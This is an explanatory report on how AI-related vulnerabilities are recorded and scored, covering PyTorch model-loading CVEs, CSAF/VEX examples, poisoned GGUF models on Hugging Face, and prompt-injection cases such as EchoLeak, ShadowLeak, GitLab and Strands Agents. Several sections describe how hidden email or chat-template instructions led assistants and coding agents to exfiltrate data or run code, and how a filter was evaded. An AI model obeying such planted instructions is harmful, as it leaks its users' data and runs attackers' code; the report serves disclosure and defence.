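Safetensors is a newer format whose files contain no instructions. Each file starts with a table listing the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading program reads the table and copies the numbers into memory. The program's own code could still have a bug, but the format gives an attacker no way to request a function call. Most models now use Safetensors, according to an advisory from vLLM, a program for serving language models (reproduced in Corgea's *vllm*). The PyTorch Foundation hosts both Safetensors and PyTorch, according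 to the project menu on the page *Building the Open Intelligence Layer* (Simpson, 2026).

### The advisory as a CSAF document

The facts about CVE-2025-32434 fit into CSAF 2.0 fairly easily. An invented response team, Example CERT, might publish them like this:

```json
{
  "document": {
    "aggregate_severity": { "text": "Critical" },
    "category": "csaf_security_advisory",
    "csaf_version": "2.0",
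    "publisher": {
      "category": "coordinator",
      "name": "Example CERT",
      "namespace": "https://example.org"
    },
    "title": "PyTorch: loading a model file can run an attacker's code",
    "tracking": {
      "current_release_date": "2025-04-18T18:00:00Z",
      "id": "EC-2025-007",
      "initial_release_date": "2025-04-18T18:00:00Z",
      "revision_history": [{
        "date": "2025-04-18T18:00:00Z",
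        "number": "1",
        "summary": "First release"
      }],
      "status": "final",
      "version": "1"
    }
  },
  "product_tree": {
    "branches": [{
      "category": "vendor", "name": "PyTorch",
      "branches": [{
        "category": "product_name", "name": "torch",
        "branches": [
          {
            "category": "product_version_range",
            "name": "vers:pypi/<2.6.0",
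            "product": {
              "product_id": "TORCH-OLD",
              "name": "PyTorch before 2.6.0",
              "product_identification_helper": {
                "purl": "pkg:pypi/torch"
              }
            }
          },
          {
            "category": "product_version",
            "name": "2.6.0",
            "product": {
              "product_id": "TORCH-2.6.0",
              "name": "PyTorch 2.6.0",
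              "product_identification_helper": {
                "purl": "pkg:pypi/torch@2.6.0"
              }
            }
          }
        ]
      }]
    }]
  },
  "vulnerabilities": [{
    "acknowledgments": [{ "names": ["Ji'an Zhou"] }],
    "cve": "CVE-2025-32434",
    "cwe": {
      "id": "CWE-502",
      "name": "Deserialization of Untrusted Data"
    },
    "notes": [{
      "category": "description",
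      "text": "A malicious model file can run code when a program opens it with torch.load, even with weights_only=True."
    }],
    "product_status": {
      "known_affected": ["TORCH-OLD"],
      "fixed": ["TORCH-2.6.0"]
    },
    "remediations": [{
      "category": "vendor_fix",
      "details": "Install PyTorch 2.6.0 or later.",
      "product_ids": ["TORCH-OLD"]
    }]
  }]
}
```

This document meets the mandatory rules. An extended validator would still warn that it has no CVSS score, no language setting, no Traffic Light Protocol label and no link to its own published address, and that its keys are not in alphabetical order.

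The severity appears only as the word "Critical" in the header. CSAF 2.0 does not support GitHub's CVSS 4.0 score, but Example CERT could add NIST's score of 9.8, which uses CVSS 3.1. The version range is shorter than OSV's list of 38 affected versions, from 1.0.0 to 2.5.1.

The document marks every older copy of PyTorch as affected, including copies that never load a model from an outside source. Whether an attacker can reach `torch.load` depends on the product that uses PyTorch, and only that product's vendor is likely to know.

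### One product, two VEX statements

Suppose that a company called Example Imaging sells PhotoSort, a program that labels photographs. PhotoSort 3.1 contains PyTorch 2.5.1. Customers can import models they have downloaded, and the program opens them with `torch.load` and `weights_only=True`. PhotoSort is affected, and the company's VEX document says so:

```json
{
  "document": {
    "category": "csaf_vex",
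    "csaf_version": "2.0",
    "publisher": {
      "category": "vendor",
      "name": "Example Imaging",
      "namespace": "https://example.com"
    },
    "title": "PhotoSort 3.1 and CVE-2025-32434",
    "tracking": {
      "current_release_date": "2025-04-22T09:00:00Z",
      "id": "EI-2025-003",
      "initial_release_date": "2025-04-22T09:00:00Z",
      "revision_history": [{
        "date": "2025-04-22T09:00:00Z",
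        "number": "1",
        "summary": "First release"
      }],
      "status": "final",
      "version": "1"
    }
  },
  "product_tree": {
    "full_product_names": [{
      "product_id": "PS-3.1",
      "name": "Example Imaging PhotoSort 3.1",
      "product_identification_helper": {
        "purl": "pkg:generic/example-imaging/photosort@3.1"
      }
    }]
  },
  "vulnerabilities": [{
    "cve": "CVE-2025-32434",
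    "notes": [{
      "category": "description",
      "text": "A malicious model file can run code through PyTorch's torch.load."
    }],
    "product_status": { "known_affected": ["PS-3.1"] },
    "remediations": [{
      "category": "vendor_fix",
      "details": "Install PhotoSort 3.2, which contains PyTorch 2.6.0.",
      "product_ids": ["PS-3.1"]
    }]
  }]
}
```

Now suppose instead that PhotoSort 3.1 accepts only Safetensors files and never calls `torch.load`. The header and product tree stay the same, but the last part becomes:

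```json
"vulnerabilities": [{
  "cve": "CVE-2025-32434",
  "notes": [{
    "category": "description",
    "text": "A malicious model file can run code through PyTorch's torch.load."
  }],
  "product_status": { "known_not_affected": ["PS-3.1"] },
  "flags": [{
    "label": "vulnerable_code_not_in_execute_path",
    "product_ids": ["PS-3.1"]
  }],
  "threats": [{
    "category": "impact",
    "details": "PhotoSort loads only Safetensors files and never calls torch.load.",
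    "product_ids": ["PS-3.1"]
  }]
}]
```

PhotoSort's SBOM has the same entry in both cases, `pkg:pypi/torch@2.5.1`, so a scanner that reads only the SBOM raises the same alert. The customer's program then keeps or closes that alert based on the `product_status` field. The result applies only to version 3.1, because it is the only product in the tree.

Either the label in `flags` or the prose in `threats` would satisfy the VEX profile, but the prose gives a customer something specific to question.

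OASIS permits only one of the five reasons per product, so the label needs to be chosen carefully. `component_not_present` would be false, because PyTorch is in the product. If PhotoSort did call `torch.load`, but only on a model shipped inside the program, the better label would be `vulnerable_code_cannot_be_controlled_by_adversary`. Example Imaging would then have to show that an attacker cannot replace the file.

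### The evidence for "not affected"

Since no validator can check the claim, Example Imaging should have evidence that it could show to a sceptical customer:

- A search for calls to `torch.load` in PhotoSort's own code and in the libraries it uses, since a library may call the function on the program's behalf.
- A list of every route by which a file can reach the program, including updates, plug-ins and saved training sessions as well as the import menu.
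- A test in which PhotoSort refuses a harmless pickle file, even after someone renames it to look like a Safetensors file.
- An automatic check that repeats the search before each release, in case an engineer adds support for older models.

A program that converts customers' pickle files to Safetensors is still exposed, even though it stores everything in the safer format, because it has to open the pickle files first.

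A product may also deserialize (turn back into objects) untrusted data other than model files. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026) describes CVE-2025-62164, another vLLM vulnerability, which affected deployments that ran vLLM as a server. An inventory that covered only model imports might have missed it.

Even a well-supported VEX statement covers only one vulnerability, so a customer should not read it as a promise that PhotoSort can open any model safely. A model's online repository can contain Python files alongside the weights, and those files can be dangerous whatever format the weights use. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, publishes software libraries that ask users for consent before running such code. In July, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three vulnerabilities in one of these libraries, Diffusers, that let a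 malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. In September, *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (CERT/CC, 2026) described a milder problem in another library, Transformers, which saved a repository's code to disk before asking for consent but still needed consent to run it.

### Repeated fixes to the same loader

PhotoSort's second statement is true only if PhotoSort never calls `torch.load`. A vendor might instead keep using the function and rely on `weights_only=True`, which takes one line of code. vLLM did this in January 2025, after a researcher reported that vLLM loaded downloaded models with the option off. MITRE's *CVE-2025-24357* (2025) lists version 0.7.0 as the fix.

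The fix lasted less than three months because vLLM installed PyTorch 2.5.1 by default, and Zhou found that the option did not work in that version. vLLM published another advisory on 23 April 2025, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* (2025), and moved to PyTorch 2.6.0 in vLLM 0.8.0. An administrator who had installed vLLM 0.7.0 and closed the ticket was still exposed and could not have learned this from the original CVE Record.

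PyTorch disclosed another vulnerability in the restricted reader, CVE-2026-24747, on 27 January 2026, also found by Zhou. The reader did not properly check a file's instructions and stated data sizes, so a malicious file could corrupt memory and potentially run code. Version 2.10.0 fixes it, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026). OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) lists 2.6.0, the version Example CERT tells people to install in its advisory, among the affected versions. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch 2.6.0 package in its "trixie" release as vulnerable.

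The later vulnerability has a score of 8.8, while NIST gave the earlier one 9.8. The difference comes entirely from one input to the formula, whether the attack requires action by someone other than the attacker. Both attacks require a person or program to load a malicious file, so the gap probably reflects the scorers' judgment more than a difference in danger.

GitHub's entry for the later vulnerability also has a product-name problem. OSV's copy, *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), names the package `pytorch` and lists only versions 0.1.2 and 1.0.2. A scanner looking for `torch` 2.6.0 finds no match there and needs the separate PYSEC entry, which uses the right name.

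After these failures, a vendor should be reluctant to write "not affected" just because its product uses the option. The option cannot justify that status for CVE-2025-32434, which bypasses it. For other vulnerabilities in which a malicious pickle file runs code, the claim holds only if the product uses a PyTorch version whose restricted reader has no known gap. Considering only these two vulnerabilities, that currently means 2.10.0 or later. The vendor should state that version and recheck the claim whenever PyTorch fixes the reader again. A product that never calls `torch.load` also needs a new VEX statement for each new CVE ID, but the evidence is mostly the same each time.

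### The malicious files themselves

Upgrading PyTorch protects a machine from files that exploit CVE-2025-32434, but the files remain in circulation. An advisory helps a vendor tell customers about a mistake in its product. A malicious model is harmful on purpose, so its author will not publish a fix, and the sites that host models have to find and remove the file.

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware, inspects pickle files for suspicious function calls, and can disable repositories. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a security project called Malspark checked all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site in November 2026 and found five malicious ones. That count includes only what Malspark's methods could recognise.

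All five models were in GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers. GGUF stores the weights as plain data, but the file can also include a chat template, a small script that arranges the user's text before the model receives it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes how the attackers abused these templates. Two of the files contained a hidden Windows program for controlling the victim's computer remotely, and their templates made the model's replies include a command to start it. The other three were meant to make AI coding agents download and run a script. Patching PyTorch would not have prevented any of this, because none of it involved `torch.load`.

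People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by 27 November. Faisal reported the next day that Hugging Face had disabled them, though one copy was still available on Ollama, another site that distributes models. A takedown also does not remove the copies already on people's machines.

Digital signatures would help when someone alters a trusted developer's model or uploads a fake under the developer's name. They would not have stopped these uploads, since an attacker can sign a malicious file as easily as anyone else. Neither a signature nor a malware scan shows whether someone has trained the weights themselves to misbehave.

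CSAF could help warn people who already have the files. Malspark could publish an informational advisory as a `discoverer` and identify each file by its hash, which an organisation could compare with the hashes in its AIBOM. The advisory would need to list several hashes per model because the attackers added the trigger to the two Windows files on 26 November, days after uploading them. Earlier downloads contain the same hidden program but have a different hash.

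## Prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot and the problem of hosted services

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in the AI assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a stranger steal a company's data by sending an email. It is an example of prompt injection, in which text placed in a model's input makes the product act against its user's or operator's intentions. Administrators could fix the PyTorch vulnerability by installing version 2.6.0, but they had no update to install for EchoLeak because Copilot is a hosted service. Microsoft had already fixed the vulnerability on its own servers when it told customers about it in June 2025.

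### What an attacker could obtain

Copilot answers employees' questions in Outlook, Word, Teams and other Office programs. It searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats and adds relevant material to the model's input. To exploit this, an attacker sent the employee an email containing instructions for the model, worded like a normal request to a colleague. If Copilot later retrieved the email while answering a question, the model could follow the instructions, pick out confidential material from the rest of its input, and write an answer that made the employee's browser send that material to the attacker. The attack required the employee to use Copilot, but not to open the email or click a link.

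The research team at Aim Security, which sells protection for AI products, found the vulnerability. The team's head, Ravia (2025), explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that an attacker could obtain anything in the model's input at the time. This included the conversation so far, any files and messages Copilot had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and organisation. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

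Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April but found further problems in May, according to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that five months was very long for such a fix, and that it took this long partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of problem to them. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, say Microsoft completed the fix on its servers in May. Microsoft and Aim disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind because it worked on a real product, but there is no evidence that anyone except the researchers used it.

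Microsoft scored the vulnerability 9.3 (critical) and NIST scored it 7.5 (high). Both judged that the attack was easy, needed no privileges and could expose a lot of confidential data. Microsoft also judged that the harm reached beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data, but NIST disagreed on both points.

### An advisory with no version and no patch

The CVE Record, which GCVE (2025) reproduces, gives the affected version of Copilot as "-" and lists no fixed version. It carries the tag `exclusively-hosted-service`, which the CVE Program requires when all the known products in a record exist only as hosted services. Copilot stays listed as affected because every record needs at least one affected or possibly affected product. A scanner that ignores the tag will therefore still report Copilot as vulnerable a year and a half after the fix.

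CSAF can express the situation better because an advisory can list a product as `fixed` without also listing it as affected. Two of Microsoft's CSAF files from 2026 show the difference between a hosted product and an installed one. *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* concerns Copilot's hosted chat, and *CVE-2026-58617 M365 Copilot for iOS Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* concerns the iPhone app.

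| Field | Hosted chat (May 2026) | iPhone app (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Name only | Versions before 2.111.4, and version 2.111.4 |
| Status | `fixed` | `known_affected` for the older versions, `fixed` for 2.111.4 |
| Remediation | None | `vendor_fix`, with a link to Apple's app store |
| Customer action | Not required | Required |
| Exploited | No | No |

A program can match the iPhone file to installed versions, as with the PyTorch advisory, but the file for the hosted service contains nothing to compare. Its `fixed` status means only that Microsoft considers the current service safe, which customers cannot check from a version number.

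Other databases often assume that a vulnerability needs a patch. In March 2026, ten months after the fix, an AI-written entry in vuln.today's *CVE-2025-32711* (2026) told readers to apply Microsoft's security updates, under the heading "No patch listed yet". AppSecure describes all versions "prior to vendor patch" as vulnerable and recommends installing the patch immediately. An administrator who followed this advice would look for an update that does not exist.

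The exploitation forecast is no more useful. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in May 2025, but on 16 November 2026 EPSS still estimated a 7.2% chance that it would be exploited, higher than for about 94% of other vulnerabilities.

### What customers need to know instead

A customer of a hosted service mainly needs to know whether someone took its data before the fix. If so, it may have to change passwords, warn its own clients or tell a regulator. The dates of exposure matter too, because a company that started using Copilot in June 2025 was not exposed to EchoLeak. EchoLeak's CVE Record does not include these dates, even though the CVE Program's rules allow a CNA to identify affected products by date as well as by version.

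Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, but did not explain in its statement how it had checked. Customers would have struggled to check for themselves, because EchoLeak sent the stolen data out through one of Microsoft's own services and the traffic could look like normal use of Office.

ShadowLeak, a similar vulnerability, left even less evidence for the victim to find. It affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that users could connect to their Gmail accounts. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the request carrying the stolen data came from OpenAI's servers, so the customer's browser and security software might have no trace of it. OpenAI received a report of the vulnerability in June 2025 and fixed it in early August. Only the vendor can properly investigate such a case, so its account of what it found is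 the most useful part of the advisory.

CSAF has room for such an account. The invented vendor of a hosted product called Example Assistant could write:

```json
"notes": [{
  "category": "details",
  "title": "Exposure period",
  "text": "Vulnerable from 3 March to 14 May 2026. Our logs cover the whole period."
}],
"product_status": { "fixed": ["ASSISTANT"] },
"threats": [{
  "category": "exploit_status",
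  "date": "2026-05-20T09:00:00Z",
  "details": "We found signs of exploitation in 12 accounts and notified their administrators on 18 May.",
  "product_ids": ["ASSISTANT"]
}]
```

The exposure period and the result of the investigation are free text, so a program can show them to an administrator but cannot reliably act on them. A public advisory should not name the 12 customers, so the vendor needs a private way to reach them. Microsoft has one for its Azure cloud customers, a message service called Azure Service Health.

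### Prompt injection in software that customers install

Version numbers work again when the product that builds the prompt is ordinary installed software. GitLab, a platform for storing and reviewing code, had a vulnerability that let an attacker use prompt injection to read a private issue (an entry in a project's list of tasks and bugs). CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* reproduces the record, CVE-2024-3303, which gives these ranges:

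| Affected versions | Fixed version |
|---|---|
| 16.0 up to, but not including, 17.6.5 | 17.6.5 |
| 17.7 up to, but not including, 17.7.4 | 17.7.4 |
| 17.8 up to, but not including, 17.8.2 | 17.8.2 |

An administrator running GitLab 17.7.2 can see that it is vulnerable and that 17.7.4 is the nearest fix.

Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a package of tools for AI agents, is just as easy to match. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* includes its record, CVE-2026-78379, published in August 2026. One of the tools runs Python code and is supposed to get a person's consent first. A crafted prompt could bypass that step and run an attacker's code on the agent's machine. Every version before 0.8.5 is affected, which CSAF can express as `vers:pypi/<0.8.5`.

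Both records use the weakness type CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". It applies when a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that makes the model fail to distinguish that data from the developer's instructions. The word "neutralization" comes from older injection attacks. A program that puts a customer's name into a database command can neutralize the name by marking it as data, so that the database will not run any of it as a command. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and has no equally reliable marker. CWE-1427 therefore identifies the mistake but does not imply that a standard fix exists.

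CNAs use CWE-1427, the label for prompt injection, inconsistently. GCVE listed only 19 records under it in October 2026, and EchoLeak was not among them. Microsoft's record first classed EchoLeak as CWE-77, command injection, as INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows, and now classes it as CWE-74, a broader category for injection of any kind. A count of prompt injections based on CWE-1427 will therefore miss EchoLeak, the best-known example.

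A version number may also describe only part of an installed AI product. CVE-2025-36730, another record in CIRCL's list, covers prompt injection through file names in the coding program Windsurf. It lists version 1.10.7 as affected, but the description adds that this was in "Write mode" with a model called SWE-1. The same version with another model might ignore the malicious file name, and the structured fields have no place to record that. (Whether the model's weights can be vulnerable in their own right is a separate dispute.)

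### Who numbers vulnerabilities in hosted services

The CVE Program used to discourage CVE IDs for hosted services. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a Cloud-Service Security Update* (2022) quotes a 2019 rule that allowed a CNA to assign an ID to a cloud vulnerability only if it "requires customer or peer action to resolve", a condition EchoLeak would not have met.

According to The Stack, security researchers had long complained that large cloud providers did not publish their vulnerabilities. In one dispute covered by TechTarget, the security company Tenable complained that Microsoft had patched a vulnerability without telling Tenable, which had reported it. Tenable's security chief, Bob Huber, cared more about transparency than about CVE IDs, and doubted that they were the right tool for problems that users did not have to fix.

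In June 2024, Microsoft announced in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) that it would publish CVE Records for cloud services. The commitment, quoted in TechBriefly (2025), covers critical vulnerabilities whether or not customers need to do anything. EchoLeak and the vulnerability in Copilot's hosted chat both got CVE IDs under this policy. Without the policy, the public might never have heard about the hosted chat vulnerability, which a Microsoft employee found.

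OpenAI, a CNA for its own products, will by contrast "generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues" (OpenAI, 2025). Its assignment policy of 20 November 2025 covers only vulnerabilities that come to light outside its standard internal security processes. OpenAI will generally assign a CVE ID to a vulnerability in software it distributes if the vulnerability is exploitable and important. The policy excludes hallucinations and jailbreaks, in which a user gets the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI asks people to report both through other channels.

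The exclusion of jailbreaks does not clearly cover prompt injection that steals data. ShadowLeak threatened the confidentiality of users' email, which is the kind of harm the policy covers. It still generally wouldn't get a CVE ID today, because the vulnerability was on OpenAI's servers.

The current CNA rules fit Microsoft's practice better than OpenAI's policy. Under the rules, CNAs should disclose a vulnerability and assign a CVE ID if the vulnerability could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the vendor needs to act or assess the risk. The potential for significant harm is enough by itself, so a CNA should not refuse an ID because customers have nothing to install. OpenAI's policy does not clearly break these rules, since "should" allows exceptions and "generally" lets OpenAI make them. But a refusal based only on where the software runs would be hard to defend, because the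 rules forbid deciding by type of technology alone.

If OpenAI accepts that an unpublished vulnerability is real but will not assign it a CVE ID, the finder can ask a CNA of last resort. Once the vulnerability is public, OpenAI's written policy can itself count as the refusal needed to involve a Root.

OpenAI's approach saves work because people treat a new CVE ID as a task, and administrators already have more CVE records than they can read. A record for every server-side repair would add alerts that nobody can act on. Some databases already mishandle such records, as the mistaken patching advice about EchoLeak shows. OpenAI can fix its service for everyone at once, but people who run its software on their own computers need to be told to update.

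Microsoft's approach helps customers judge the service they pay for. A company deciding whether to connect an AI assistant to its email would want to know how often outsiders could have read that email, and how long the vendor took to stop them. Other vendors can also learn from the record. Aim waited to publish until Microsoft had finished the fix, and hoped that companies with similar products would then check their own.

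For serious vulnerabilities, Microsoft has the stronger case. The extra alerts are fixable, because a scanner can use the `exclusively-hosted-service` tag to keep hosted vulnerabilities out of the patching queue. If the vendor publishes nothing, customers have no comparable way to learn about the vulnerability. Huber's doubt was still reasonable, because a CVE ID for a hosted service is of little use without information about who was exposed and when.

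### Scoring an attack that works only some of the time

A language model may follow the instructions in a malicious email one time and not the next, but CVSS has no field for a success rate. In version 3.1, the closest field is "attack complexity", which is either low or high. According to Microsoft's iPhone advisory, low means an attacker needs no significant prior knowledge and can expect "repeatable success". High means the attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control.

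Microsoft and NIST both rated EchoLeak's attack complexity as low. If Microsoft had rated it high, its score would have been 7.5 instead of 9.3. CVSS 3.1 allows only these two ratings, however often an attack works, and doesn't define a success rate that separates them.

This choice accounts for a 0.9-point difference between two of GitLab's scores. GitLab rated the complexity of CVE-2024-3303 as high and scored the vulnerability 6.4. In October 2026, it rated the complexity of another prompt injection, CVE-2026-96893, as low and scored it 7.3. All the other inputs to the two base scores are the same. The attacks may have differed in difficulty, but the records do not give success rates that would let a reader check.

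An attack with a low success rate is also a threat, because an attacker can repeat it. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and 100 emails are easy to send. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a filter that blocks one email will probably block an identical copy, but an attacker can vary the wording.

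CVSS 4.0 handles this somewhat better because it adds a separate input, "attack requirements", for conditions that the attacker does not control, including cases where an attack may need several tries. Amazon scored its Strands vulnerability under both versions. Under 3.1, it set the complexity to high, which lowered the score from 9.8 to 8.1. Under 4.0, it left the complexity low and marked the requirements as present, which lowered the score only from 9.3 to 9.2. The smaller reduction seems more accurate for an attack that anyone can repeat with little effort.

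Neither version shows how reliable the attack is, and some people have proposed scoring AI vulnerabilities differently. Drafts of the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), a project of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, combine a CVSS score with ratings for traits of the AI agent, such as its autonomy, its access to tools and how unpredictably it behaves. AIVSS gives a higher score to an unpredictable agent, which is harder to defend. However, a particular attack on such an agent may also be harder to carry out, and CVSS can give an unreliable attack a lower score.

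Vendors can also set their own severity levels. Microsoft labels the hosted chat vulnerability "Critical" on its own scale, although its CVSS score of 7.5 is only "high". Adding the measured success rate, with the number of attempts, the date and the model tested, would be more informative than a vendor's severity level. CSAF could carry those figures in a note today, but a program could not sort by them.

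### When a vendor can call it fixed

In the hosted chat advisory, Microsoft writes in the human-readable explanation that it has "fully mitigated" the vulnerability, but sets the machine-readable field for the same repair to `fixed`. These are different claims under Spring and colleagues' distinction between fixes and mitigations.

Some changes to an AI product count as fixes. EchoLeak needed a way to get data out, and Microsoft could close that route with ordinary code. If the program that displays Copilot's answers cannot contact outside addresses, data cannot leave through the display, whatever the model writes. Engineers can test this like any other security rule.

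Microsoft already had a filter for malicious emails when Aim found EchoLeak, but Aim got past it by wording the instructions as if they were meant for a person. Reddy and Gujral point out that natural language has no fixed structure to check against, so a filter can only estimate whether an email is malicious. Retraining the model to ignore instructions in emails has a similar limit, because it reduces how often the model follows them but can't guarantee that it never will.

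Testing can show that attacks succeed less often, but it cannot guarantee that they will all fail. If 300 test attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. That figure applies only to attacks like those tested, and a real attacker will look for other kinds.

The CVE Program takes a similar view of filters. Under its rules, a CNA should not normally treat a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. A new wording that gets past Copilot's email filter would therefore not usually get a CVE ID by itself. By the same reasoning, a better filter is weak grounds for declaring the underlying vulnerability fixed.

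Copilot's history supports this caution. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack in which a malicious email made Copilot gather data from the user's inbox and hide it in a link. Microsoft fixed it in July 2024 after a report that February. The victim had to click the link, but within six months Aim had found a method that needed no click. If a fix is incomplete, the CNA may assign a new CVE ID or keep the old one, so readers cannot tell from the number of IDs how often a vendor has had to repair the same weakness.

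CSAF has no product status for an attack that has become less likely to succeed. A vendor that has only improved a filter could leave the product under `known_affected` and describe the filter as a `mitigation`. This would be accurate but would produce an alert that never goes away, so vendors have a reason to mark the product `fixed` instead. The VEX reason `inline_mitigations_already_exist` does not fit either, because it requires protections that prevent exploitation.

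Vendors can avoid some of this difficulty by defining the vulnerability narrowly. For example, code can stop Copilot's answers from sending data to an outside address, and a vendor that has done this can reasonably mark that vulnerability `fixed`. The possibility that Copilot will obey instructions in a stranger's email is a much broader problem. Gruss thinks solving it will take either better separation of instructions from data inside the models or mandatory controls in the applications around them.

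## Whether flaws in model weights should get CVE identifiers

PyTorch and Copilot have CVE Records because each is a product whose vendor can repair it. Weights are harder to classify because they contain no faulty line of code to correct when the model misbehaves. But thousands of products may contain the same downloaded weights, just as they may contain the same software library, and a flaw in the weights can affect all of them. People who disagree about CVE IDs for models come close to agreeing about weights that an attacker has sabotaged, but they disagree more about unintended behaviour, such as repeating private records from the training data.

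### A thought experiment from 2020

Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning got CVE IDs. They considered assigning an ID first to a training algorithm and then to a trained model.

Spring and colleagues considered gradient descent, which trains a model by adjusting its weights in small steps to reduce its errors. CERT/CC had warned that attackers could make classifiers trained this way mislabel almost anything, but the warning had no CVE ID. The researchers concluded that the flaw qualified for one under the CNA rules of the time. A single ID would cover all products, because nobody knew a secure way to train a model with gradient descent. Several analysts at CERT/CC still wanted to treat the flaw as a general type of weakness, like the entries in CWE, because nobody owns gradient descent and some models never receive input from an attacker. Many organisations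 also require their staff to fix anything with a CVE ID, and no fix existed. Spring and colleagues did not resolve the disagreement in their paper.

A trained model is a better candidate because it has a version, can stay in use for years and usually has an identifiable publisher. The example here was a T-shirt. Other researchers had designed a printed pattern that hid its wearer from two widely used models for detecting people in images. Spring and colleagues worked through the six services that make up vulnerability management:

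| Service | What they expected if such models got CVE IDs |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Little change, except that many academic researchers would now count as finders of vulnerabilities |
| Report intake | A large number of reports, most of them scored as critical |
| Analysis | No known root cause, but a specific model and attack for engineers to work on |
| Coordination | No list of the vendors that use a given model, and some researchers less willing to share models |
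| Disclosure | A clash between academics, who publish attacks without warning anyone, and security teams, who expect notice |
| Response | No simple scan to find affected systems, but more specific advice than for an algorithm |

Users could be advised to counter the T-shirt without changing the model, either by using infrared cameras, since a pattern that fools them is harder to make, or by requiring people to wear a uniform.

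The CVSS scores are high because they are based on the reasonable worst case, and a general-purpose model could end up steering a car. Spring and colleagues gave the gradient descent flaw the maximum score of 10.0, even though they assumed that no confidential data would leak.

A bigger difficulty was that an attacker who knew a model's defences could fool any model that existed at the time. Every release would therefore have had at least one unfixed CVE ID. Spring and colleagues thought this might be a useful warning to people who rely on models for security. But the warning wouldn't help anyone choose between models, because it would apply to all of them.

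The number of CVE IDs issued for flaws in model weights would depend almost entirely on which models and which flaws the CVE Program chose to count. An earlier estimate of several hundred a year at most, which would be a tiny share of the CVE Records of 2026, is out of date because Hugging Face alone now hosts more than three million public models.

### The Proofpoint and Face ID records

At least two early CVE Records involve the behaviour of a trained model. One is for Proofpoint Email Protection, a filter for business email. The filter's scores for each message were included in the email's headers, the technical lines that travel with it. An attacker could collect enough scores to train a copy of the model, study the copy, and write malicious emails that the real filter would rate favourably.

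The record, MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* (30 March 2020), shows how poorly the format suited the problem. The description gives the affected product and a cut-off date of 8 September 2019, but the fields for vendor, product and version all contain "n/a", so a program that reads only those fields cannot match the record to anything. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) gives the weakness type as "Incorrect Comparison", which does not describe copying a model. The severity score is 3.7, far below the critical scores that Spring and colleagues predicted. It reflects a small loss of confidential information but not the malicious emails that might get through as a result.

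This record is weak evidence for giving CVE IDs to flaws in model weights, because Proofpoint could stop the leak without changing its model, by leaving the scores out of the headers.

The other record, CVE-2019-8760, is a closer precedent. It concerns Face ID, Apple's face-recognition login. Spring and colleagues quote Apple's description of the fix as "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple fixed the model, but the record names an Apple product with a version number, and customers could install an ordinary update. A CVE ID for a product can therefore cover a flaw in its weights, as long as the vendor controls both. The dispute is mainly about weights that people download and build into their own products.

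### NVIDIA's case against

The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also publishes AI software, thinks CVE IDs almost always belong to the code around a model. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two tests for any flaw that someone wants to number:

- Has the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property?
- Is the problem specific to this model, so that a CVE ID would help users find and fix it?

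NVIDIA answers no to both for most attacks. If an attacker copies a model by sending it huge numbers of questions, NVIDIA blames the service that allowed unlimited questions or returned too much detail with each answer. If an attacker gets a model to repeat its training data, NVIDIA considers this expected model behavior and holds the surrounding system responsible for preventing the leak. For jailbreaks and altered images that a model mislabels, it says the application should have detected or limited the hostile input. When a model file runs malicious code, the fault lies with the file format or the framework that opened it, as with PyTorch.

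NVIDIA compares a model to a database. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a web form, and the website passes it to the database without checking it. The database works as designed, so the CVE ID goes to the website.

The comparison works well for model copying, but less well for refusals. A database vendor does not promise that its product will reject harmful commands, whereas AI developers train their models to refuse certain requests and often advertise the results. It is therefore hard to say that a model is working as designed when it complies with a request it was supposed to refuse.

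The second test is also stricter than ordinary practice. Spring and colleagues point out that two web browsers with buffer overflows get separate CVE IDs. The separate IDs are useful because each vendor can fix the overflow in its own browser. The test for a model should therefore be whether its developer can fix the flaw in that model, even if other models have similar flaws.

Developers can sometimes fix a flaw in model weights by training a new set. For example, one of the remedies NVIDIA suggests for leaked training data is differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence a result. Developers commonly apply it during training, which produces different weights. Users would then need to know which set to download.

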